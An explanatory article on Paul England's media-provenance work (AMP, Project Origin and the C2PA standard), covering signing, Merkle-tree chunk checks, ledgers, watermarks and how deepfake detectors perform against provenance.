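# Paul England's work on media provenance as a defence against deepfakes

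## Paul England and the argument for signing media instead of detecting fakes

Paul England is a computer security engineer at Microsoft and the lead author of AMP (Authentication of Media via Provenance), which lets publishers sign their pictures, sound and video so that viewers can check where they came from. Provenance means the origin and editing history of a media file, or a method of recording them. In *AMP*, England, Malvar and colleagues (2020) propose provenance as a defence against deepfakes, which are recordings synthesised or altered with machine learning to pass for real. The more obvious defence is a detector, a program that judges from the content alone whether media is synthetic or manipulated. England and his co-authors start their case for provenance from the expectation that detectors will lose to deepfakes in the long run.

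England came to the subject from hardware. His doctorate is in condensed matter physics, and he has spent most of his career on trusted computing, which aims to build machines that keep a computation safe even when other software on the same machine is hostile. *A Trusted Open Platform*, which he published with Lampson and colleagues in 2003, described Microsoft's plan for a personal computer on which a program could protect itself from the operating system, the device drivers and any other running software. According to an undated biography from ERVA, the Engineering Research Visioning Alliance, he later led work on what was then the latest specification for the TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security processor that keeps cryptographic keys where ordinary software cannot copy them. He also promoted DICE, a very cheap security foundation for tiny devices. He is a member of the National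 Academy of Engineering.

An undated Microsoft Research page lists England as a Distinguished Engineer in its Cloud and Infrastructure Security Group. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft technical report from January 2026, names him among its twelve authors. Almost all his publications on media are joint work, so the views in them belong to the groups that wrote them. He also gave a video talk, "Tech Minutes – Project Origin and AMP". According to a one-line description in Microsoft's *Project Origin* (2022), it covers AMP and Project Origin, the coalition of Microsoft and news publishers that adopted AMP.

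### One signed photograph

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. Software on the camera computes a hash of the file, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes. AMP uses the SHA-256 algorithm, which produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. The camera then makes a digital signature by combining the hash with a private key, a secret number under the newspaper's control. A reader's program computes the hash of the file it has received and uses the newspaper's public key to check that hash against the signature. If somebody has painted out a car, the check fails. The reader also needs to know that the public key belongs to the newspaper. A certificate is a statement to that effect, signed by an organisation that the reader's program already accepts. The private key can be kept in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area that runs code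 and holds keys out of reach of the rest of the machine, so malware that takes over the camera's other software cannot copy the key.

Because the hash is so precise, recompressing the flood picture for a phone screen breaks the match between file and signature just as a forgery does, even though a reader would notice no difference. Much of AMP's design addresses this problem.

### What copy protection had already shown

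Eighteen years before AMP, England had worked on a different problem with some of the same tools. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), which he wrote with Biddle and two other colleagues, concluded that copy protection mostly could not stop people from sharing music, films and software. All four worked at Microsoft but wrote in their own name.

By "darknet" they meant all the networks and technologies that people use to share digital content, from peer-to-peer services to copied CDs and passwords in emails. They assumed that some users will always get a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy whatever they can copy and find interesting, and that fast connections link these users. On these assumptions, even rare failures can defeat a protection system. If one expert breaks one player, a clean copy can reach thousands of people who could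 not have broken one themselves. The knowledge gained from breaking one device sometimes also lets people break every other device of its kind, a weakness they called "break-once, break everywhere". Their example was DVD encryption. Code for breaking it spread over websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such code.

They allowed that even a weak system would hold up well if people shared only inside small, isolated groups, but they did not expect the groups to stay isolated.

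Biddle and colleagues were harsher about watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture or sound itself. The entertainment industry was then considering players with built-in watermark detectors that would refuse to play unlicensed copies. They pointed out that a player with such a detector is less useful to its buyer than one without, so only a law could make these players widespread, and that simple changes to a file could remove the watermarks they knew of. Their objection about keys bears most on England's later work. Most watermarking schemes used the same secret key to insert the mark and to find it, so every detector sold had to contain that key, and typically all of them contained the same one. They expected someone to extract the key and share it over the darknet, which would defeat the scheme. Users would replace a software detector with another program. A hardware detector,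 they thought, would be useless within days, while buyers expected to keep the device for years.

Copy protection restricts what owners may do with their machines and so turns them into attackers, whereas provenance lets viewers check where media came from. The version of *AMP* that England, Malvar and colleagues presented at a conference in 2021 makes much the same distinction. Their system verifies who produced a piece of media and is not meant to track or authorise the people who consume it. *AMP* does not cite the darknet paper, however, and any closer comparison is an inference from reading the two papers together.

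The comparison mostly favours provenance. A program that checks a signature needs only the public key, so there is no secret on the viewer's machine to extract. Viewers also gain little by breaking the checker. Young and colleagues write that people who attacked the checking program on their own devices would only be "attacking themselves", but that malicious software could still intercept the result and change it.

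Two difficulties carry over from 2002. Somebody will always be able to strip the signature from a file and pass the bare file on. The result is unsigned rather than forged, so the viewer is in the same position as if there were no signing system. The second difficulty is more awkward. A camera's owner may want to sign a fake, and, much as in 2002, the secret is inside a device that belongs to the person with a reason to misuse it. England's background in secure hardware is relevant to photographs because of this second difficulty.

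### The argument in AMP

The AMP paper begins with the tools that now let people with no special training make convincing fakes. England and his colleagues concede that experts and statistical classifiers still find small flaws in some fakes, but they expect progress to remove those flaws soon. They think detection may help for a while but is ultimately "destined to fail". Once neither people nor programs can reliably tell a fake from a recording, people may believe fakes and also have grounds to doubt genuine footage. Viewers then have to judge a clip by its source. If they know that it came from a particular broadcaster and that nobody has altered it since, they can rely on their opinion of that broadcaster.

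The argument for signing media depends on a forecast that deepfake generators will outpace detectors. England and colleagues cite six papers on deepfake detection but test none of the methods, and they give no results over time to show that detectors are falling behind. The forecast is open to question because detectors benefit from the same advances in machine learning as generators.

There is a theoretical reason to agree with the authors, though they do not give it. A detector relies on some statistical difference between synthetic and real media. Call that difference *d* (statisticians call it the total variation distance), where 0 means the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 means they never overlap. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2. As generators improve, *d* shrinks, and at *d* = 0 even the best detector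 does no better than chance. The formula does not show how fast *d* shrinks or whether it ever gets near zero for video of real events, which are empirical questions.

The case for provenance would hold even if the forecast were quite wrong. England and colleagues count simple manipulations, such as changes to the timing of a clip, among the threats, alongside sophisticated ones. Provenance could also help when somebody reposts genuine footage of a riot with the wrong year. A perfect detector of synthetic media would correctly pass the footage, but a signed record of who published it and when would give viewers at least a chance of spotting the false date.

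England and colleagues separate two things that a valid signature can establish. One is integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the file since the signer signed it. The other is provenance proper, which comes from tying the signing key to an identity that the viewer knows and trusts. But validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true", as Young and colleagues write. The photographer in the flood example may have staged the scene, or an editor may have put the wrong town in the caption before signing, and the reader's program will accept the file either way. A propaganda outlet can also sign its videos, which lets viewers reliably confirm that the outlet made them.

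"Authentic" means that a file comes unaltered from its stated source. Whether its content is true depends on the source's honesty and care. Signing therefore helps people who already have an opinion of the publisher, but is much less useful for judging an eyewitness video signed by a stranger.

### How well detectors work

Six years after the AMP preprint, Young and colleagues, including England, estimated how accurately detectors could identify fakes. In their most favourable estimate, based on analyses from Microsoft's AI for Good team, they "speculate" that proprietary detectors could reach an accuracy of about 95% on media from known generators, provided nobody has doctored the media to fool the detector. Real photographs that a generator has partly filled in or extended are harder to detect. Fake audio is also harder, because languages, accents and recording quality vary so much.

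Publicly available detectors do worse. Young and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shilin Yan and co-workers in which the precision of such detectors fell below 70% on leading generators and difficult test images. Precision is the share of flagged images that are synthetic, while accuracy is the share of all images classified correctly, so comparing 95% with 70% does not show exactly how much better the proprietary tools are.

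Detectors catch fewer deepfakes when an adversary tries to evade them. Young and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marija Ivanovska and Vitomir Štruc, who used diffusion models, a common type of image generator, to disguise deepfakes. With the detectors set to raise few false alarms, the attacks often pushed the share of deepfakes caught below 70%, and sometimes below 30%. In the Microsoft team's own experiments, black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the detector's answers, succeeded 41% of the time at first, but only 2% of the time after the team trained the detector on the attackers' images. Young and colleagues expect such training to stop the less sophisticated attackers, but success against attacks a detector has trained on is weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

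England and colleagues had expected the difference between real and fake to vanish "soon", but on these figures it had not vanished by January 2026. If 95% accuracy is about right on a balanced test, *d* was still at least 0.9 for the known generators, which are the easy case. The forecast looks much more accurate where somebody is actively trying to deceive, which is the case that matters for disinformation.

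Even a detector that is 95% accurate can flag more genuine pictures than fakes when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform screens a million pictures, of which 10,000 are synthetic, and its detector misclassifies 5% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine pictures. It catches 9,500 fakes and misses 500. It also flags 49,500 genuine pictures, so about five in every six flagged pictures are real.

Young and colleagues worry most about fakes that get through. They describe a paradox in which people rely more on a detector as it improves, so its remaining mistakes are the most trusted and do the most harm. On the imaginary platform, about one in 1,900 of the pictures that pass is a fake when the error rate is 5%, and one in 9,800 when it is 1%. At 1%, a viewer would be foolish to doubt a picture that had passed, even though 100 fakes would have passed too.

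This argument is based on reasoning, not measurement. The number of fakes that slip through has dropped from 500 to 100, but each one has become more believable. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on how viewers behave, which Young and colleagues leave to later studies. The paradox also applies to signatures. If people learn to trust a mark of provenance, the first convincing fake that carries it will do a lot of damage. But the errors arise differently. A detector makes some errors in normal use, while a misleading signature requires a stolen key, a subverted device, or a signer who lies or makes a mistake.

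Another weakness of public deepfake detectors is that a forger can use them to adjust a fake until it passes. Biddle and colleagues noted a similar problem in the darknet paper, where they wrote that once watermark detectors are everywhere, a pirate can easily find out whether he has removed the mark. To make testing harder for forgers, Young and colleagues recommend that companies give detection tools only to known partners, limit the number of queries and withhold the confidence scores. These restrictions keep the tools from most of the people who would like to use them. Signature checks don't need such limits, because seeing a check fail does not help a forger produce a signature that passes.

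A detector can mislead even when its result is correct. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can use an image generator to make a near copy, then have a detector correctly identify the copy as synthetic. This makes the original look suspect too. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against the charge that a real picture is fake. They also expect it to become less meaningful to ask whether a picture is synthetic, as phones and editing software apply AI improvements to most pictures. A detector would then have to distinguish cosmetic changes from those that alter what the picture shows, which they call a difficult problem.

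### Media that nobody signed

Signing doesn't help with unsigned pictures, and most pictures will be unsigned for years. In 2021, England and colleagues called this gap the biggest obstacle to adoption. They advised that software should show provenance information only when it was useful, and should warn of a missing record only after most media had one. Until then, a missing signature means almost nothing. A forger using an open-source generator will not volunteer a record of how he made the fake, so anything learned about such a file has to come from its content.

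The AMP paper did not deny this. It called work on detection "orthogonal" to its own and said that the AMP service could include detectors. Microsoft took a similar position in public, and its *New steps to combat disinformation* (2020) said that no single technology would solve the problem and that the company was working on two. By 2026 Young and colleagues gave detectors a firmer role as an additional line of defence. They would use detectors as a last resort for media that every other method has missed, and as the main defence against adversaries who run open-source or custom-built models. They also expect detectors to remain important for forensic experts who know how these tools fail.

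That is hard to reconcile with the AMP paper's "destined to fail", since a method with no future cannot be the main defence against anyone. Microsoft was blunter still on its Project Origin page in 2022, saying that AI would not be able to detect synthetic media either. England, Malvar, Horvitz and Jenks are named as authors on both the AMP paper and the 2026 report, but joint texts don't show whether any of the four changed his mind. The two positions are consistent only if the AMP forecast means something narrower than it says, namely that ordinary viewers will not be able to rely on detection to decide what is real. The 2026 figures support that narrower claim fairly well, but not the idea that detectors will stop working altogether.

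## How the AMP system signs and checks media

The photograph of the flooded street needed only one hash and one signature. Video is harder because viewers start watching before the whole file arrives and rarely get the same copy the publisher made. England and his colleagues designed AMP with streaming video in mind, and most of its complications come from these two problems.

### From newsroom to browser

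In the publishing sequence that England and colleagues described in 2020, a broadcaster first makes several compressed copies of a video for different screens and connection speeds, then hides a watermark in each. The broadcaster must add the watermark before hashing a copy because the watermark changes the file, and a hash taken earlier would no longer match.

Next the broadcaster creates a manifest, a signed record that ties claims about a media file to hashes of that file. The claims can be just the publisher's name and a title. The hashes cover each whole file and short pieces of it, called chunks. The manifest's own hash serves as its identifier. The broadcaster registers the identifier and a copyright notice on a ledger, an append-only record in which anyone can detect later tampering, and gets back a signed receipt. It then uploads the manifest to a searchable database and releases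 the video.

The viewer's browser hashes the chunks and looks up those hashes in the database to find the manifest and receipt. It checks that the hashes match, that the publisher's signature is valid and that the ledger issued the receipt. If all three checks pass, it shows the viewer who published the report. If it finds no manifest, it looks for the watermark.

England and colleagues see the database as a stopgap. They would rather put the manifest inside the video file, so that the browser could check it without contacting another service, but that needs new browser standards. They built both versions, modifying the Chromium browser to handle manifests inside the file and writing a browser extension for separate ones. The extension works on any YouTube video whose manifest is in the database. It shows a green check mark for an authenticated video and a blank icon for any other.

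An altered and re-encoded video also gets only a blank icon, because none of its hashes are in the database. Microsoft suggests players might warn viewers when a video does not match its manifest, but a player can do that only if it has the manifest.

The extension also has to download a second copy of the video, because the player fetches data in pieces that do not line up with AMP's fixed chunks. The extension checks this second copy, not the one on the screen, so a dishonest website could in principle send the genuine video to the extension and a doctored one to the player. That risk is tolerable in a demonstration, and the modified browser avoids it by checking the video as it plays.

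### What AMP assumes about attackers

England and colleagues assume that the computers of legitimate publishers, distributors and viewers are secure and that nobody has taken over the AMP web service. For the ledger, they assume only that its software and the secure enclaves it runs in are intact. They also assume that nobody can find two files with the same SHA-256 hash or forge a signature without the private key.

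This leaves an attacker who can make, alter and repost anything but cannot break into any of these machines. Most people who spread fake clips fit that description, but an intelligence service fits it poorly, because it might go straight for the newsroom's signing key. England and colleagues list stolen keys, flaws in enclaves and malware at every stage among the threats to AMP, but if malware in the newsroom gets a fake signed, every later check will pass.

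The viewer's program also has to identify whose key signed the manifest. AMP uses a hierarchy of certificates headed by the coalition that runs the system. In England and colleagues' example, the coalition issues a certificate to an imaginary Transnational Press Syndicate, which issues certificates to its British and American bureaus. A bureau can certify individual journalists or collect their material and sign it centrally. The coalition's certificate is the only one the viewer's program has to trust in advance, because the program can follow the chain down from there. Each certificate limits what its key may do, such as signing manifests or adding timestamps. England and colleagues expected the coalition to delegate identity checks to the companies that already do them for secure websites.

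### Checking a video while it plays

A player cannot use a hash of the whole file to check a video until the last byte arrives, and by then the viewer has probably watched it. The check also fails if the viewer skips ahead, if a slow connection makes the player switch to a smaller copy, or if some of the data in a broadcast never arrives.

The simplest way to check media in pieces is to use a list of hashes, one for each chunk of, say, 256 kilobytes. The player needs the whole list before it can start checking, and England and colleagues worry that such lists can be quite large. A ten-minute report in ten-second chunks needs only 60 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,920 bytes. A two-hour film in two-second chunks needs 3,600 hashes, about 115 kilobytes, for each version of the film.

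A Merkle tree lets the player start with less data. It is a tree of hashes in which each hash above the bottom row is computed from the two below it. England and colleagues draw one for a video with seven chunks. In the table, H means the SHA-256 hash of two values joined together.

| Row | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | D3,0 = H(D2,0, D2,1) |
| Row in the manifest | D2,0 = H(D1,0, D1,1); D2,1 = H(D1,2, D1,3) |
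| Row above the chunks | D1,0 = H(D0,0, D0,1); D1,1 = H(D0,2, D0,3); D1,2 = H(D0,4, D0,5); D1,3 = D0,6 |
| Hashes of the seven chunks | D0,0 to D0,6 |

There is no eighth chunk, so D0,6 moves up a row unchanged. The signed manifest contains only D2,0 and D2,1. Without other hashes, the player would have to download four chunks before it could compute D2,0 and check any of them. So the publisher sends a few extra hashes with each chunk.

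The first chunk comes with two extra hashes, D0,1 and D1,1. The player hashes the chunk to get D0,0, combines that with D0,1 to get D1,0, and combines D1,0 with D1,1 to get D2,0. If the result equals the D2,0 in the manifest, the chunk is genuine. The extra hashes don't need to be signed, because a forger would have to find a fake chunk and extra hashes that produce the same D2,0.

Both versions of the AMP paper give the second extra hash as D1,2, which must be a mistake. In the paper's diagram, D1,2 covers the fifth and sixth chunks, which are in the other half of the tree, so it cannot be used to compute D2,0. D1,2 is the only extra hash needed for the seventh chunk.

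A tree over *n* chunks has ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ rows above the chunk hashes (the brackets mean rounding up). If the manifest contains the row *r* steps below the root, each chunk needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ − *r* extra hashes. For seven chunks and *r* = 1, that is 3 − 1 = 2. For the two-hour film with only the root in the manifest, it is 12 hashes, or 384 bytes a chunk. Over the whole film these add up to almost 1.4 megabytes, twelve times the size of the plain list, but the tree lets checking start at once, from any point in the film.

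### Copies in other formats

If the broadcaster makes the compressed copies itself, it can list them in one manifest as facsimiles, meaning different encodings of the same content. Two file formats at five quality levels, for example, make ten facsimiles. The core of the manifest contains only a hash of each facsimile's description, and the player fetches the full description, with its chunk hashes, for the copy it is playing. England and colleagues set no technical limit on what a publisher may call a facsimile, and AMP does not check whether the copies show the same content, so the viewer has to trust the publisher.

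Another company often makes the copies. For example, a content distribution network (CDN), which stores videos close to viewers, may re-encode the report after the broadcaster has signed it. The CDN can then sign a transformation manifest, which contains hashes of the new copy and the identifier of the broadcaster's manifest. In the 2020 version, the CDN also labels the change as a simple re-encoding, a complete copy, a partial copy or an edited copy. By signing, the CDN claims that the new copy has the same meaning as the original.

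A dishonest company with a valid certificate could fake an interview, point back to the broadcaster's manifest and label the fake a re-encoding, and every hash and signature would still be valid. England and colleagues therefore advise viewers' programs to accept the link to the original manifest only if they trust whoever signed it. The signature identifies who made the false claim, which gives a wronged broadcaster something to act on, but England and colleagues do not say how anyone would settle the dispute. They also suggest that an independent service could compare the two videos and sign for those it finds equivalent. This would again rely on a program to judge content, though comparing two videos is easier than deciding whether one of them is real.

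Two publishers may sign the same video. England and colleagues suggest that viewers' programs could consider only the oldest manifest. This works for a broadcaster that registers its report before release, but badly for an eyewitness who posts a video without registering it, because whoever registers a copy first becomes the apparent source.

### The ledger and its receipts

A valid signature shows who made a manifest. The ledger adds a dated public history that its operator cannot secretly rewrite, and a publisher could search that history for manifests it never made. AMP's ledger runs on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), open-source Microsoft software for organisations keeping a shared record without fully trusting one another or the cloud company that hosts it.

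*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) explains how CCF makes a receipt. Each entry becomes a leaf in a Merkle tree that covers the whole ledger, and CCF signs the root of the tree at regular intervals. A receipt contains a signed root and the hashes that lead from the entry up to it, so a program can check an entry much as it checks a video chunk. The program needs only the manifest, the receipt and the ledger's public key, and doesn't have to connect to the ledger. If the ledger has a billion entries, a receipt contains about 30 of these hashes, which take up a little under a kilobyte.

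CCF runs inside secure enclaves, and Howard and colleagues assume the machines' operators may be hostile. Users still have to trust the processor's maker and the code inside the enclave. An operator could also shut down the service, because the design doesn't defend against deliberate attacks on availability.

The damage from one compromised enclave depends on how the machines agree on each entry. In the ordinary mode that England and colleagues describe, the record is safe only while every enclave is secure. In a stricter mode, it stays safe if attackers control fewer than a third of them. (The 2021 paper also says that 3*f* + 1 enclaves can withstand *f* + 1 compromises, but the 2020 version correctly gives *f* + 1 as the number that destroys the record's integrity.) By 2023, Howard and colleagues presented CCF with an agreement protocol designed to tolerate crashes, and they argued that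 stricter protocols were unrealistic in a cloud where the parties do not all run their own machines. The record's safety therefore depends more on the enclaves than the AMP papers suggest.

England and colleagues write that nobody can reverse an entry once the ledger has issued a receipt for it. But Howard and colleagues write that if most of the machines fail together, CCF restarts from whatever copy of the ledger survives, and recent entries may be missing. The restarted service has a new public key, so users can tell this has happened.

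Ledger entries are permanent, so a publisher that makes a mistake withdraws the manifest by adding a revocation to the ledger, and the database deletes the manifest. But a program that already has the manifest and its receipt can still check them offline, and both will pass. Some viewers' programs may therefore still accept a report that the broadcaster has retracted.

AMP's ledger relied on SGX, Intel's enclave technology. According to Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* documentation, CCF can now also run on AMD processors. Microsoft is withdrawing its managed CCF service and recommends that customers move to Azure confidential ledger, which is built on CCF.

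### Could it handle the world's news video?

England and colleagues planned for up to a billion new ledger entries a day, an average of about 11,575 a second. They tested the ledger on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In a single region, it handled 34,316 entries a second on one machine and 30,013 on seven. Splitting seven machines between the United States and Europe left the rate almost unchanged, though the average delay rose from 164 to 248 milliseconds. At the lowest of these rates, the ledger could absorb bursts of about 2.6 times the expected average.

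England and his colleagues also wrote an equivalent application for Hyperledger Fabric, an open-source blockchain system. On three faster machines in Microsoft's own data centre, it managed only 1,726 entries a second, while CCF reached 52,798. CCF was therefore about 31 times as fast on the same machines, or 18 times as fast if one uses its Azure figure for three machines. Microsoft was testing its own product against a rival, but an outside test cited in the paper put an earlier version of Fabric at about 3,500 entries a second, still far too slow. CCF has since become faster. Howard and colleagues measured 64,800 writes a second on five machines, and 118,000 with the enclaves switched off, so the enclaves reduced the speed by nearly half.

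The estimate for the database is less convincing. England and colleagues imagine 10,000 publishers, each of which uploads 100 ten-minute videos a day. Every video has 60 chunks, and CDNs turn each original into 99 further versions. That makes 365 million original videos a year with about 22 billion chunks, or 2.2 trillion chunks with all the versions. (Counting versions, there are 36.5 billion videos a year. The 2020 paper rounds this to 37 billion, while the 2021 paper prints 3.65 billion, a misplaced decimal point.)

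The AMP paper allows 64 bytes for each chunk and concludes that an index of all known chunks would take 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one large cloud machine. This estimate is too low because it covers only the 22 billion original chunks. The index must also include the re-encoded versions, which most viewers receive, and all 2.2 trillion chunks would need about 140 terabytes for each year of video. That would take more than one machine, which is still feasible because, as the paper points out, hashes are easy to divide among many machines.

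They also timed the database on four YouTube videos, each 29 to 44 minutes long. Storing a manifest took between 6 and 48 seconds, which is short enough for a publisher to wait. Retrieving one took about a third of a second, which a viewer would hardly notice.

### The watermark

If a platform re-encodes the report and nobody signs the new copy, the copy's hashes match nothing in the database. The watermark is meant to lead the viewer's program back to the original. It contains an identifier for the report, a web address where the publisher keeps its records, and the publisher's signature over both.

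AMP hides each bit of this message by making many tiny changes to the sound in a noise-like pattern. England and his colleagues used 512 changes per bit in their tests. A decoder that knows the pattern adds up the changes and can recover the bit even if compression has damaged some of them. The researchers call the watermark "fragile" because they tune it to survive light editing but not heavy editing, such as the insertion of a fake face. They publish no measurements of how much editing it survives. They built it only for audio, so a forger who swaps the pictures and keeps the soundtrack would leave it intact.

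To test whether the watermark spoils the sound, England and colleagues used a standard program that predicts how listeners would rate the damage, from 0 for none to −4 for the worst. Four YouTube soundtracks scored between −0.74 and −1.51, where −1 means perceptible but not annoying and −2 means slightly annoying. They report no audible distortion in preliminary experiments, but the scores suggest that an attentive listener might hear some distortion in at least two of the four.

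The watermark also needs no secret key, so anyone along the distribution path can read it. This answers the objection about keys in the darknet paper, but it lets forgers test whether they have removed the mark. Young and colleagues, including England, were later more cautious. They advised companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before making watermark detectors public.

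Forgers can copy the watermark as well as remove it. Suppose one reads the message from the broadcaster's flood report and inserts it, signature included, into a fake report about a burst dam. The viewer's program extracts the identifier and address, checks the signature and finds it valid, because the broadcaster signed those two items. The signature doesn't cover the sound or the pictures. The identifier and address only show where to find the record of a genuine report, so the program still has to compare the fake with that record.

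England and colleagues say that the program can contact the publisher to authenticate the file, but not how it should compare the file with the publisher's version. A cryptographic hash would not work, because an honestly recompressed copy would fail too. The procedure in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* uses a fingerprint, a value computed from how media looks or sounds and designed to survive small changes. Comparing fingerprints would expose the burst dam at once, but might not reveal a single changed word on a road sign in a flood report.

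## From AMP to Project Origin and the C2PA standard

AMP needed publishers to sign their reports and other companies to leave the signatures in place, and Microsoft could arrange neither alone. Three news organisations were already working on the same problem: The New York Times in its News Provenance Project, and the BBC and the Canadian public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada in a joint project. Microsoft and the three organisations combined their work as Project Origin. *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing* (Aythora, Burke-Agüero and colleagues), the partners' joint paper for the 2020 IBC broadcasting conference, traces the alliance to events sponsored by the non-profit Partnership on AI, notably a meeting in London in May 2019.

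Forgers were using news publishers' names. Much of the publishers' audience now saw news on other companies' platforms, where anybody could put a broadcaster's logo on an invented report. Aythora and colleagues feared that forgers would soon use deepfakes to imitate the broadcaster's presenters and studio sets as well. They considered three defences: teaching viewers to be more sceptical, detecting fakes, and establishing provenance. They thought teaching scepticism was effective but worked against decades of effort to build trust in news brands. Like England and his AMP co-authors, they thought detectors might help only for a short time.

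They proposed using AMP as the provenance service to cover the path from publication to the viewer's screen. The publisher would vouch for everything before publication under its own editorial standards. If naming a reporter would put him in danger, a recognised organisation could vouch for the footage without giving details. Small publishers could sign with a standalone tool or upload their media to a cloud service that would make the manifest for them.

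The partners also brought different ideas about what to check and what to show. The BBC had built a browser extension that compared audio fingerprints, which still match after recompression but cannot reveal changes to the pictures. Microsoft's extension compared exact hashes. The New York Times had studied readers and found that familiar details, such as a photograph's date, place and source, built more trust than descriptions of the technology.

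Aythora and colleagues wanted players to mark unsigned media with a neutral signal, like the blank icon in AMP's extension. A fake bulletin with the BBC's logo would therefore look the same as any other unsigned clip, and only a viewer who knew the BBC signed all its reports would have reason to be suspicious. At first, Origin could confirm genuine reports but do little about the fakes that had worried the publishers.

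### England's documented part

England is one of the IBC paper's 25 authors, 16 of whom worked at Microsoft. The names are in alphabetical order, so his position does not indicate how much he contributed. When it describes manifests and the ledger, the paper refers readers to AMP, which it cites under his name.

He is also an inventor on two patents about media provenance, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Paul England*. One, granted in September 2024, is about fragile watermarks, and his co-inventors are Henrique Malvar and Eric Horvitz. The other, granted in March 2025, is about provenance for live streams, and its inventors include Andrew Jenks, Samuel Wenker and Kevin Kane. Most of the other recent patents on the list are about secure hardware.

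Microsoft's accounts of the years after the IBC paper mostly credit the company and its partners, and England's contribution to the resulting standard can be traced through AMP. Young and colleagues, including England, credit the original idea and prototype to a Microsoft Research team led by Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer. Jenks, another AMP author, was chairing the standards body by October 2024.

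### Two projects become one standard

Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative was working on a record that would follow a picture from the camera to the newsroom's editing system, where Origin's record began. According to Horvitz (2024), in *Together*, the two efforts joined to create the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which they launched in February 2021. Microsoft lists the founding members as Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. The New York Times and CBC/Radio-Canada are not on that list.

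C2PA published version 1.0 of its standard in January 2022. According to Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*, Project Origin's technical specification then became part of C2PA, and its news-specific work went to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organisations.

### Inside a C2PA manifest

Suppose the newspaper's photographer takes the picture of the flooded street with a C2PA camera. The camera first writes assertions, which are statements about the file. At least one must describe an action, such as creating the file or opening it for editing. Under C2PA's guidance, a newly created picture also needs a source type. One of the possible values means that a trained AI model generated the picture.

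Another assertion contains a hash of the picture, which C2PA calls a hard binding. The hash leaves out the manifest's bytes, since the manifest is usually stored in the same file.

Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the camera then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it. If the assertions are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and H is the hash function, the claim contains H(*a*₁) to H(*a*ₙ). A forger who repaints the water has to change the hash in the binding. That changes the binding's hash in the claim, so the signature no longer matches the claim.

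Next, an editor crops the picture. The editing program makes a new manifest for the cropped version, lists the original as an ingredient, and attaches the original's manifest. A reader who has only the cropped picture cannot recompute the original's hash, because some of the pixels are gone. So the editing program checks the original when the editor imports it and records the result in the new manifest. The reader has to rely on the program that made this record for every step before the last one.

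The history can also have gaps. If the editor crops the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA and later opens it in one that does, the new manifest need not record the crop. Whoever signs that manifest still implicitly vouches for the crop, according to an explainer from C2PA.

The reader's program checks the signature and the hash, as in AMP. It also checks the signer's certificate against a trust list, which lists the certificate issuers or signers that the program accepts.

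### What C2PA kept from AMP

| | AMP | C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | In a searchable database, or inside the file for a modified browser | Usually inside the file, with online storage as an alternative |
| Ledger | An entry and a signed receipt for each manifest | Optional |
| Certificates | One hierarchy under the coalition's own certificate | A trust list |
| Streaming | A tree of chunk hashes | Merkle trees, and signed segments for live video |
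| Watermark | An identifier, an address and the publisher's signature, hidden in the sound | A watermark or fingerprint that leads to the stored manifest |

C2PA puts the manifest inside the file, as England and his AMP co-authors had wanted all along. Its bigger departure from AMP is making the ledger optional, which it justifies by pointing to the complexity, energy use and limited capacity of blockchains. AMP's ledger, however, had been designed to avoid the capacity limit and had handled tens of thousands of entries a second. C2PA can instead use time stamps from authorities on a second trust list. A time stamp shows that a signature existed by a certain date, but it does not let the BBC search for manifests that somebody else has signed in its name, which AMP's ledger would have allowed.

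Live video needed a new method because a publisher can't build a hash tree over a report until the camera has recorded all of it. Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) reports that version 2.3 of the standard added a way to sign live broadcasts. In a demonstration that Kirk Haller describes, the broadcaster divides the stream into segments of a few seconds and sends a signed message with each one. The message refers to the exact bytes of its segment, and the player checks it during playback, so it can detect altered or reordered segments. With four-second segments, a two-hour football match needs 1,800 signatures, while a recording of the same match needs only one.

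England's live-streaming patent covers the same subject, but its title and date do not establish whether C2PA adopted the method.

### From naming publishers to labelling AI output

AMP was for publishers who wanted viewers to be able to identify them, while C2PA now also serves companies that want, or are required, to disclose that an image is AI-generated. By October 2024, Microsoft was attaching Content Credentials to images from Designer, Copilot, Paint and some of its Azure OpenAI models, according to Ho's *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*. OpenAI, Meta and Google had announced in February 2024 that they would adopt the standard.

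A newspaper gains when its signature stays attached to a picture, because readers who trust the paper will trust the picture, but someone who generates a fake to deceive gains by removing the label that marks it as AI output. Such labels are therefore useful mainly when nobody has tried to remove them. Young and colleagues expect attention to return to certifying authentic media, and they call "certifying reality itself" a priority.

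C2PA also changed what the signature identifies. Version 2.0 removed all references to the identity of people and organisations from the core standard, a change that C2PA (2024) summed up in its slides as "The How not the Who". A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, now handles identity. This protects the privacy of people who sign, but AMP's argument depended on viewers recognising the publisher. A manifest that lists only a camera model and an editing program doesn't help a viewer decide whether a bulletin came from the BBC.

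The IPTC fills this gap for news by keeping a C2PA-compatible list of verified news publishers, along with the certificates needed to check them. Microsoft Research still advises the IPTC, and has also built a prototype that lets signers prove a picture is authentic without revealing who they are.

C2PA's own trust list instead shows whether a product follows the standard. Its Conformance Program, launched in 2025, certifies software that makes or checks manifests and the authorities that issue certificates. The program also governs how those authorities issue and revoke certificates and, according to C2PA (2025), covers the list of time-stamp authorities. A product's place on the trust list is not evidence that its user is honest, because a forger who buys a certified camera still gets a certified signature.

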